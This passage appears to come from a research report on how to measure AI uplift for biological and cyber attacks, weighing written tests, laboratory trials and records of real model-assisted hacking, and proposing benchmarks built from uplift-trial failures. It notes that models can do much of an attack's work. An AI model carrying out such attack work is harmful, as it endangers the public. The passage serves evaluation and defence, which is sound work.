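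Written tests and laboratory trials may err in opposite directions. Written tests probably overstate practical uplift, while the novice trial may have understated it because participants were still learning how to use the models. These opposite errors don't show that the true uplift lies between the large gain on paper and the small one in the laboratory. Lawlor and colleagues also require the methods to address the same question, and answering a question about cells is a different task from growing them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer simulations and laboratories. It recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

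The sources on hacking corroborate each other better. Each has a weakness: simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones, Anthropic's records depend on its own analysts, and Dream's archive came from attackers who were careless. But these weaknesses are largely unrelated, and all three sources indicate that models can do much of the work of an attack. They do not measure uplift, even together, because none includes a comparison with similar attackers who lacked a model.

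*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary methods in advance, so researchers don't have to hope that the flaws of existing studies happen to differ. For biology, SecureBio suggests combining an uplift trial with a cheap benchmark. Researchers would use the trial's records to find where a model's bad advice made people fail, build the benchmark from those failures, and run it on each new model. Rodriguez and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they checked whether 2026 models still made the mistakes that had misled participants in the novice trial. The benchmark would have to predict the results of a second trial before anyone could rely on it, because fixing one piece of bad advice may only let a novice reach the next obstacle.
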